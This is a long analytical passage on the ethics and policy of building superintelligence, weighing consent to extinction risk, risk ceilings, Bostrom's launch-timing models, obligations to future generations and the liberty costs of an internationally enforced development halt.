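Russell has compared AI companies to people playing Russian roulette with every human being on Earth, and TeamDay's *Stuart Russell* quotes him adding "without our permission". In Market Realist's *Top researcher warns Big Tech's AI race is like playing 'Russian roulette'* (2026), he calls it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to allow this. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had previously worked at OpenAI, said that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026).

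The argument behind these remarks has four premises:

1. Building superintelligence exposes everyone on Earth to a serious chance of death.
2. Most of those people have not agreed to it.
3. Nobody may impose a grave risk on people without their agreement unless each of them could accept the justification.
4. At the present level of risk, there is no such justification.

It follows that nobody may build superintelligence until the risk is much lower. This conclusion depends on the last premise, which people who make the argument often leave out.

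Whether everyone is in danger is a factual question. Franzen denies that everyone is, and is more worried that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others. This disagreement is about the odds and does not affect the rest of the argument.

### What the public has agreed to

It is hard to say whether people have agreed to the risk, because pollsters did not ask in the main polls of 2025 and 2026 what chance of extinction people would accept. For *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. By the institute's analysis, a majority thought that developers should never build expert-level AI, or should build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. The institute classed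 just under one in ten as "bought in". If "safe" means free of risk, the majority's limit is stricter than Russell's, but respondents may have meant only ordinary standards of safety.

In an online poll for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The firm then asked whether to suspend development to reduce the risks, since AI had already become good enough, or to continue, since advanced AI could bring important benefits (wording from the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*). Suspending development was the choice of 48%, while 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know.

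At least 15% of the sample must therefore have seen a moderate risk or worse and still not chosen a pause. Some may have thought the benefits worth the danger, but others may have been undecided or doubted that a pause would work. A CBS News poll from the same month, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

A web page by Kruger comes closer to the missing question. It invites visitors to vote on building superintelligence, given a 90% chance of utopia, with every disease cured and everyone richer than the richest person alive today, and a 10% chance that every human dies. Superintelligence would be built if a majority voted yes. But the page's visitors are not a representative sample of the public, and even a fair majority vote would not mean that the people who voted no had consented.

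### Traffic, and the people a halt would let die

Nobody can get the agreement of eight billion people, and societies routinely impose risks without consent. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or roughly 1 in 7,000, many of them pedestrians, yet few people think governments should ban cars. This is a good objection to the view that imposing a risk always requires actual consent.

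Under the consent argument, a risk needs only a justification that each person could accept, and traffic arguably has one. Nearly everyone who faces the danger also benefits from roads, voters can demand lower speed limits, and the risk to each person is small. In the shared forecast, the race plan carries a 15% risk, about a thousand times a person's yearly risk from traffic, so a justification that works for cars may not work for superintelligence.

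The idea of justifying an act to each person comes from contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Contractualists think an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They compare people's complaints one at a time, so small gains to millions do not add up to outweigh one person's death.

It is unclear whether a person's claim rests on her odds beforehand or on what finally happens to her. Johann Frick discusses this question in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), using the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is sure to save every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The second vaccine is better for every child if we judge by the odds, but about a thousand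 children will die, and if we judge by outcomes, any one of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

Frick defends judging risks by people's odds rather than by outcomes. Judging by outcomes seems to condemn much of ordinary life, including traffic, since somebody is almost certain to die so that others can travel more easily. But he does not think good odds excuse everything. Researchers could not draw lots and then perform lethal experiments on the losers, because when the experiment began they would be unable to justify it to those people. By the same reasoning, a developer who discovered just before launch that a system was deadly could not justify launching it by appealing to the better odds of a year earlier.

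Whether we judge a risk by each person's odds or by the eventual outcomes matters less for extinction than for traffic. Either everyone dies or nobody does, so the chance that someone will have a complaint equals each person's chance of dying. On the race plan, both are 15%. A contractualist who discounts complaints by their probability therefore reaches the same answer with either approach.

The more difficult objection is that a halt also imposes deaths without consent. About 60 million people die every year, and if superintelligence could cure diseases, some of those who died during a twenty-year ban would have lived had it come sooner. The halt plan would launch superintelligence seventeen years later than the race plan, and an 85-year-old would probably die in that time. If she expects quick cures, the race plan gives her better odds even at a 15% risk of extinction. A healthy 30-year-old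 would probably survive the wait, so the race plan's extra 13 percentage points of extinction risk make her odds worse. If people judge the plans by their own odds of survival, neither is acceptable to everyone.

Defenders of the consent argument need to say that these complaints differ in strength. The 30-year-old objects to other people putting her in danger, and the 85-year-old objects to other people blocking a rescue. Many people think the complaint about danger is stronger, though the halt plan would also use force against developers who want to help. Medicine regulators similarly keep untested drugs from dying patients. Critics reply that patients should be free to risk their own lives. This reply has some force in medicine but much less for superintelligence, because the 85-year-old would be risking everyone else's life too.

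The consent argument is a strong objection to a company or government unilaterally imposing a 10% or 15% risk. But it does not determine how much risk is acceptable, and it less clearly supports a long ban on a technology whose risk has become small.

### A ceiling and a cost

A person with a risk ceiling L rejects every plan whose risk exceeds L, however large its benefits, then picks the best of the remaining plans by whatever else they value. Jones's planner instead weighs risk against benefits.

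Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how a risk ceiling would affect the pace of AI development. He starts with a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to limit the existential risk from each leading company to, for example, 1% a month. That is about 11% a year, over a thousand times HSE's limit for the public. The proposed limit looks less lax when compared with the group's estimate of a 75% chance that developing AI at full speed would lead to an irreversible loss of human control over it.

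In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research that makes every later model less dangerous. Nobody knows how well the safety research will work. A ceiling on danger makes the company wait longer if the research turns out to be weak, whereas a rule that fixes how much computing power goes to each use keeps the dates the same and lets the danger vary. Gan sets his ceiling so that it causes a year of delay if safety research works as well as he assumes. The delay grows to 25 months if the research works half as well and to 52 months if it works a quarter as well.

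The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan shows that if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no rule can keep both the risk ceiling and a one-year limit on delay. Someone who promises both has to say which they would give up. A supporter of the race plan would presumably keep the limit on delay, and someone who thinks imposing the risk wrongs people would keep the ceiling. Gan's figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments and are not estimates, but the conflict would exist with other numbers too.

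Gan reports the remaining risk and the services that customers lose separately, without converting one into the other. This leaves a gap in the guidance, because a ceiling on risk gives no reason to go below it. If safety research works as well as he assumes, the policy of the type he studies that meets the ceiling with the smallest loss gives up 4.1% of five years of services and leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Another policy gives up 13% and leaves a 2% chance. HSE's middle band addresses this problem by requiring operators to keep reducing risks that are already under the limit.

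A monthly ceiling also limits total risk only loosely. Over the 30 months that Gan's deadline allows, his ceiling guarantees only that the total stays below 77%, although the risk in his simulations is much lower. A limit on the total makes more sense for an event that can happen only once.

### A 1% limit on the shared forecast

Suppose someone thinks that nobody may impose a total extinction risk of more than 1%, which is very lenient by Russell's standards. All three plans exceed this limit in the shared forecast, with a risk of 15% for the race plan, 10% for the diffusion plan and 2% for the halt plan. The halt plan as described exceeds it because it ends in a launch after twenty years, when some danger remains.

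For someone who accepts at most a 1% risk, the best response to a remaining risk of 2% depends on its source. If the risk fell by a tenth each year, extending the halt by seven years would bring it below 1%. But if part of it comes from secret projects during the ban, a longer ban gives those projects more time, and the person would want tighter inspections, even though these would restrict liberty somewhat. If the launch itself is the main danger and waiting does not reduce it, they would want a ban with no end date.

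If no plan can get the risk below 1%, the limit alone is not enough to choose between plans. One fallback is to pick the least dangerous plan, which is the halt plan, as it was under the starting values. Another is to treat the limit as a rule about one's own conduct and never launch a system that carries more than a 1% risk, whatever others do. These fallbacks conflict if a rival is about to launch at a 15% risk and one's own country could launch first at 10%. Someone who wants the least danger would launch, while someone following the rule would refuse and accept the greater danger to the world.

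Russell thinks the heads of AI companies are in a similar position. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he says he believes each of them wants to disarm but cannot do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its head. A rule about one's own conduct would still require each of them to stop. Someone who cares about the total risk would see less point in one company stopping, and would press governments to stop them all.

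## Present people and future generations

The 85-year-old and the 30-year-old who judge the halt plan by their own odds are both alive, and neither represents the people who may be born over the next thousand years. Anyone choosing between a fast plan and a slow one has to decide how much those future people count, because a delay is a great loss to people alive now but almost no loss to a very long future.

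On the person-affecting view, the only interests that matter are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Extinction is bad on this view because it kills everyone alive, and the absence of later generations is no further loss. On the impersonal view, which is one of the starting values, that absence is also a loss, probably a far larger one than eight billion deaths.

### Parfit's three outcomes

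The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case that separates the two views. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranks these from best to worst in that order. Most people think the greater loss lies between peace and the 99% war, but Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" (quoted in Prindle Institute, 2022).

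With eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills another 80 million. On the person-affecting view, going from peace to the 99% war is therefore about 99 times as bad as going from the 99% war to extinction. The impersonal view also counts future generations. The 80 million survivors could rebuild and have descendants for as long as the Earth remains habitable, and killing the survivors too would prevent all of those lives.

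Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019). The British Psychological Society describes a survey in which researchers gave 1,251 British people versions of the case. In the basic version, where the lesser catastrophe kills 80% of people, fewer than a quarter thought the step from that catastrophe to extinction was the greater difference. Yet respondents strongly agreed that humanity has a moral duty to prevent its own extinction. When comparing the catastrophes, they may have been thinking about the deaths rather than the centuries afterwards, so the survey is weak evidence that they hold the person-affecting view.

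The main argument for the person-affecting view is that nobody is worse off for never having existed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for the related claim that improving the lives of people who would otherwise not exist does not make the world better. The main argument against the view is that our choices affect who gets born. A halt and a race would lead different couples to meet and different children to be conceived, so within a few generations the two plans would produce entirely different populations. If a reckless plan left its population a miserable world, it would make none of them worse off, since they would not otherwise exist. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives no reason to object to the plan on their behalf, which is hard to accept. Because our choices affect who gets born, counting "people who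 will exist whatever we choose" also adds hardly anyone to those alive today.

### What a delay costs humanity

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out what the impersonal view implies about delay. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support about 10¹⁰ people. If humanity will one day settle it, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives, which seems like a reason to hurry.

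Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could plausibly cause would last decades at most. If the future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, the 13-point difference in risk between the halt plan and the race plan in the shared forecast would justify waiting 130 million years, while the halt plan takes 17 years longer.

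The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and that it doesn't count for less when many other people exist. Bostrom thinks the conclusion holds even if the last two assumptions are weakened somewhat, for example by a modest discount on later lives. In Jones's model, too, the planner accepts less extinction risk in exchange for wealth when the discount rate is lower.

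Delay has one cost even on this view, because something else could wipe out humanity during the wait. A simple model by Binder (2021) weighs that background risk against the falling risk from AI. Let b be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and k the rate at which safety work reduces the AI risk. Humanity's chance of coming through is highest if it launches when a further year would raise the chance of a safe launch by no more, in proportion, than b. That happens when the AI risk has fallen to

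b / (b + k)

Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and the AI risk falls by 10% a year, which makes k about 0.105. Humanity should then launch when the AI risk is down to about 1%. From a starting risk of 15%, that takes roughly 26 years.

Under the shared forecast, the halt plan ranks first unless the background risk exceeds about 0.8% a year, or 15% over the two-decade halt. The Metaculus forecasts that Growiec and Prettner report leave about two percentage points of risk by 2100 for all causes other than AI, or 0.03% a year. So an impersonal planner who accepts the shared forecast has little reason to hurry, even allowing for other dangers.

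### The 97% cutoff

Bostrom noted in 2003 that the person-affecting view could instead favor speed. If no living person will see the benefits of advanced technology, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a very large disaster but one of the same order as poverty or disease. If some living people could survive long enough to gain enormously, speed becomes important, because they have to be alive when the technology arrives.

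In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) leaves future generations out. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He argues that never building it is not a safe option, since about 170,000 people die every day.

His simplest model is a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person alive has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would develop treatments that keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

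(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The cutoff is high because success would make lives very long. If success added only 20 years to the 40 that remain, perhaps because ageing proved impossible to stop, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

Bostrom's average also assumes everybody gets the treatments. If one person in a hundred lived for 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be about 54 years and the cutoff 25%. The other 99 would gain nothing, so no risk would be worth taking for them.

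### How long the living should wait

Launching now or never are not the only choices, and people may prefer to wait while safety work reduces the danger. Bostrom's timing model has nearly the same form as Binder's, but the cost of a year's delay is a living person's chance of dying that year, not humanity's chance of going extinct. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before a launch, 1 in 40, and m₁ the chance after a successful one, 1 in 1,400. Average life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the AI risk has fallen to

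(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. An impersonal planner with the same forecast would wait until the risk was 1%. The table applies Bostrom's formula to several rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
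| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

An early launch makes sense when progress is slow, because waiting achieves little, or when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. Long waits make sense only when the danger starts out very high and falls slowly.

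The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It has everyone dying at the same rate regardless of age, so one in 40 people, or 200 million, die in the first year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. The actual rate is lower because most deaths come late in life and half the world is younger than about 30. At that rate, a planner who expects the risk to fall by 10% a year should wait until it is about 6%, not 19%. The 6% threshold would rise as today's population aged, but if the risk started at 20%, people would still wait considerably longer than the table suggests.

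Bostrom adds other values to the model one at a time. Discounting later years at 3% a year lowers the launch point from 19% to 15%, because centuries of extra life count for less while an early death counts almost in full. But if life after a launch is also much better than life now, discounting can raise the launch point, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. If life becomes twice as good, the launch point at the same discount rate is 25%. It can never exceed 34%, however good life becomes.

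Risk aversion also favours waiting. Few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom uses studies of how people value length of life to set gamma, a measure of risk aversion, at 0.26 for years of life, far below the 2 that economists often use for money. At 0.26, the highest acceptable risk of death in the now-or-never choice falls only from 97% to 93%. Someone would need a gamma of about 0.97 to turn down a 10% risk of death for a chance at 1,400 years. So two people who care only about the living and agree about what AI would do can still disagree about launching, because they value very long lives differently.

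Giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off favours an earlier launch. The old and the sick cannot wait for a safer launch, and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. But some people think that anyone who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. On this view the young have the stronger claim, and a longer wait is better for them. Bostrom rejects this because much of what makes old age unappealing, such as illness and loneliness, would disappear if AI succeeded. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

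### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system, because they can then test it directly and use its abilities in their work. He assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, people alive today do best under an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it fully.

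Bostrom's policy fits none of the three plans exactly. A halt would stop development before anyone had the finished system, and he thinks a pause that early would do little good. The race plan reaches the capability quickly but includes no pause unless the leader is willing to give up some of its lead. Bostrom prefers that kind of pause because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, though he notes that current leads are only a few months long. He is warier of government-imposed pauses, partly because enforcing one might require a strong control apparatus.

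He also says the person-affecting view is one of several ways to evaluate the question, and he leaves the impersonal view for later work. He does not think the analysis by itself supports any particular policy, because nobody can simply set the date of superintelligence and attempts to change it have other effects.

### Objections to counting only the living

Like Jones's models, Bostrom's treats a shared risk as equivalent to certain deaths. A 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as killing 97% of people for certain and giving the remaining 240 million very long lives. Most people would be horrified by the certain deaths, and by Parfit's reasoning the gamble is even worse. A defender can answer that the cutoff shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is right, and that killing people by lottery may be wrong for reasons that do not apply to letting a technology proceed.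 This is a fair answer, but it means accepting that raising average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

Another objection is that living people care about more than their own lifespans. Many want their families to continue and humanity to have a future. Bostrom accepts that old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people to hurry for their parents' sake, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. But he includes only relatives who are already alive. A modest concern for people not yet born changes the answer a lot, even for someone who mostly cares about the living. Suppose launching now carries a 15% risk, and that risk falls by 10% a year. In Bostrom's model, a person who wanted only to maximise her own life expectancy would launch at once. If she would give up a tenth of her life expectancy for the sake of later generations, she would wait about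 eight and a half years, by which time the risk would be 6%.

Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would make a longer wait sensible. If people could expect ageing to slow by 90% within five years, he says, they might do best to launch in 50 years, since most of them would still be alive. In his model, doubling the years people have left from 40 to 80 lowers the launch point from 19% to 10%. He tests several death rates but does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results leave out a possibility that could change them.

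The Swedish statistician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, is angrier about the paper. He thinks restricting the analysis to existing people lets Bostrom reach reckless conclusions and then disown them as the implications of just one perspective. If safety work achieved nothing, the model would favour an immediate launch at a risk of 95%. Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Telling them they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalism, he says, and Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches, but he does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

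Haggstrom's complaint about disowning conclusions seems too harsh, because philosophers often isolate one view to see what follows from it. *Astronomical Waste* did this for the impersonal view without recommending a ten-million-year delay. His point about consent is stronger, because the surgery comparison wrongly presents a launch as a choice that each person makes for himself.

### Barnett's case for ordinary standards

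Haggstrom treats the focus on living people as a flaw. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends it, mainly because he doubts that anyone can predict the far future. He points out that experts on housing policy disagree about its effects twenty years ahead, even though they have far more data than anyone has about AI. He also says that almost nobody applies longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now, to other decisions. No government, for example, would accept a devastating war because a calculation predicted large benefits over the next billion years. He thinks AI policy should give people alive today the same weight they get in other decisions.

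Extinction is the obvious exception because it is permanent. Barnett replies that an AI able to destroy humanity would outlive it and might build its own civilisation. In that case eight billion people would have died, but the universe would not be empty. Anyone who sees no worth in a future without humans will reject this reply, and the shared forecast's starting values assign no worth to such a future.

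Barnett would accept a one-year delay to cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At 170,000 deaths a day, the figure is about 620 million, and not all of those deaths would be preventable. One point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, about as many as die from all causes in 16 months. Someone who counts deaths among the living equally would therefore wait at most 16 months to remove a point of risk, while an impersonal planner would wait ten million years.

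Much of Barnett's disagreement with supporters of a halt is factual. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would barely reduce the risk, because cars, planes and anaesthetics became safer through use, not through long periods of study beforehand. He also doubts that specialised medical AI could deliver the benefits alone. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. His argument is a reason to doubt that medicine would lengthen lives much during a halt.

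A commenter on Barnett's post agreed that societies learn by adapting to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that adapting is harder when change is faster. Learning from use therefore seems to support the diffusion plan better than the race plan.

One objection to delay is that we cannot steer the far future. Barnett says that supporters of delay must show that it would have a lasting and predictable effect. Many hopes about influencing distant generations would fail this test. Another reader replied that some broad predictions are possible. Someone who knew five million years ago that humans were coming could have guessed that they would dominate and that chimpanzees would decline, even without foreseeing anything specific. Human extinction passes the test more easily than most effects, since no later event would undo it. But a delay helps the far future only if it reduces the risk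 rather than merely postponing it, so the impersonal argument for waiting would fail if a launch in twenty years were as dangerous as a launch in three.

### The shared forecast for someone alive today

Under the starting values, a plan's score was humanity's chance of survival. A person-affecting planner who expects very long lives after a successful launch would instead score it by a living person's chance of surviving to benefit from one. The table calculates this by multiplying the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch does not kill everyone. It first uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, then the actual rate of about 0.8%.

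| | Halt plan | Race plan | Diffusion plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives (impersonal score) | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| A living person survives the wait, at 1 in 40 a year | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| A living person reaches a successful launch, at 1 in 40 a year | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| The same, at the actual death rate | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

If 1 in 40 people died each year, the race plan would rank first and the halt plan last. This reverses the original ranking without changing any belief about AI, so it is a value crux between the two views. At the actual death rate, the three plans tie. The halt plan would save about a billion living people, on average, by cutting the risk by 13 percentage points, but about a billion people would die during the 17 extra years of waiting. The person-affecting view therefore removes the halt plan's lead but doesn't by itself favor racing. Priority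 for the old, the sick and the poor would favor the race plan, and concern for descendants would shift the ranking back towards the halt plan.

Even at 1 in 40 a year, the reversal depends on how much a successful launch would lengthen lives. If a successful launch raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the halt plan would come first again, giving someone alive today an expected 51.4 more years of life, compared with 50.9 under the diffusion plan and 50.2 under the race plan.

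## The liberty cost of enforcing a global halt

Besides causing delay, a global halt would restrict some people's freedom, because it has to stop companies, researchers and governments that would rather carry on. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is specific enough to show who would lose which freedoms. Like an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), it borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher's team cites precedents for nearly every article, but points out that a precedent shows only that a measure is feasible.

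### What enforcement would require

The cap on training falls mainly on AI companies. Before a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, give officials access to its data, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, either of whom could refuse. Hobbyists would be little affected, because reaching 10²² FLOP would take about a week on 16 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chips that the draft uses as its reference. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already follow similar registration and approval rules. The numerical limit resembles the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in a 1974 treaty.

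The rules on chips would reach further, requiring anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) to keep the chips in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register the chips. Owners could keep them and continue running existing AI models, but would have to accept inspectors, cameras and perhaps a mechanism that lets officials switch the chips off. Sales to countries outside the treaty would almost stop. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities in a similar way, and the United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips. But AI chips have far more everyday uses than nuclear fuel, so similar inspections would intrude on a wider range of businesses.

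The research rules would affect individuals most. They cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and the design of better AI chips. The treaty would forbid doing, funding, teaching or publishing the research it considers most dangerous. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on these topics and monitor who employs them. Scher's team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Applied work, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

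The closest parallel is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some facts about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, discovers them. American courts have never settled whether this violates free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works. Scher and colleagues also cite the arms-export rules that held back private use of encryption until 1996. That precedent is less reassuring, since encryption now protects everyday online shopping and banking.

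Force is the last resort. Against a state that refuses to stop, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb data centres, and the others would agree not to treat this as aggression. The attacker would have to limit civilian harm and stop once the threat ended, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the June 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as precedents. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft, presents the treaty as a defensive military coalition of former rivals against an urgent common threat. A government that doubted the threat would disagree, and the treaty would apply to that government even if it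 had not signed.

None of these restrictions has an end date. The treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, decides by consensus, so either country could block a proposal to lift the ban. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still face attack if it then worked towards superintelligence.

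### Three kinds of freedom

People who object to all this may have different freedoms in mind. The most familiar is freedom from interference, which a person has to the extent that nobody stops her from doing what she wants. By this standard, the treaty restricts a few companies and perhaps tens of thousands of researchers a lot, and everyone else very little. Most people could still use the AI models they have now, but would have to wait for better ones.

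A second idea, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has developed, is freedom from arbitrary power. On this view, a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because he could give one at any time without answering to the slave. The treaty does worse by this standard. The United States and China could amend it together and ignore the suggestions of every other member. The head of the technical body could immediately widen the range of restricted research for up to thirty days without the Council's approval. A computer scientist in Brazil would live under rules that neither she nor her government could vote on. But this objection applies to how the draft distributes power, not to halting itself, and a larger council, an appeals court or a fixed date for renewal would partly address it. Scher and colleagues also reply that, without a halt, perhaps one to ten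 people would end up controlling superintelligence.

The third is free inquiry, the freedom to investigate a question and tell others what one finds. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion harms everyone, because people lose the chance to discover that they were wrong. This problem is acute for a ban on AI research. One way to learn whether more capable systems would be dangerous is to build slightly more capable ones and study them, and the treaty would stop most of that work. Alignment research would remain legal, but researchers disagree about how far it can go without better models. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate in which the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that theorising before interesting systems existed had led the field into dead ends. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that the few alignment researchers he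 had asked still had plenty to do with GPT-4. Models have improved a great deal since then, so researchers would probably have more to study during a halt than either of them assumed.

Scher's team concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but thinks a halt would fail without it, because better algorithms would keep making AI more capable even under a cap on computing power. Restricting thousands of scientists would also help keep billions of computer users from being monitored. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit at the same rate to keep the same assurance, and it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. Soon after that, they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher's team considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. These are good reasons to restrict research for anyone who already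 accepts a halt, but they don't show that a halt is worth having.

### Liberty as a cost and as a right

Some people weigh each loss of liberty against the gain in safety and accept it if the gain is large enough. Others treat liberty as a right and refuse to infringe it even when infringing it would lead to a better outcome. Robert Nozick defended the second view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought that rights limit what we may do to other people, and that we may not violate one person's rights even to prevent more violations by somebody else.

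Someone who treats liberty as a right can still accept some measures in the treaty. A company that trains a superintelligence may kill people who never agreed to the danger, and few theories of rights include a right to do that. A defender of rights could therefore support the cap on training for the same reason she supports the consent argument. The ban on publishing is harder for her to accept, because a scientist who describes a better algorithm harms nobody unless other people misuse it. Air strikes are even harder to accept, because they may kill technicians and cleaners who have done nothing wrong.

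A strict defender of rights might then want a treaty with the caps but without the publishing ban or the air strikes. If Scher and colleagues are right about algorithms, such a treaty would soon stop working, and she would have to reject any lasting form of the halt plan, however high the extinction risk.

Many people who believe in rights allow exceptions when the stakes are extreme, so they have something like a risk cutoff for suspending a right. They might support jailing a scientist for publishing an algorithm if the alternative were a 15% risk of extinction, but not if it were 0.1%. They also have reason to examine how the race plan would affect liberty, since a government trying to stay ahead would probably also rely on secrecy, export bans and military threats.

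### The argument from a vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument for accepting large losses of liberty to prevent a catastrophe, though it is not specifically about AI. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. Bostrom credits luck for the fact that nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

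Bostrom asks readers to imagine that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. Secrecy would fail, because physics students would soon work it out. Governments might confiscate glass and batteries, punish possession on the spot, pay informers, raid homes and monitor everyone's communications. Many cities would still be destroyed, but Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario because the alternative is civil war with nuclear weapons.

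Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, as Bostrom describes it, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

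If AI may be a black ball, strong prevention may be justified. Superintelligence as MIRI describes it is in one way worse than easily made nuclear weapons, because a well-meaning company could kill everyone by mistake. But it is easier to prevent, because training a frontier model currently takes thousands of expensive chips, and companies that want to make money respond to fines and inspections.

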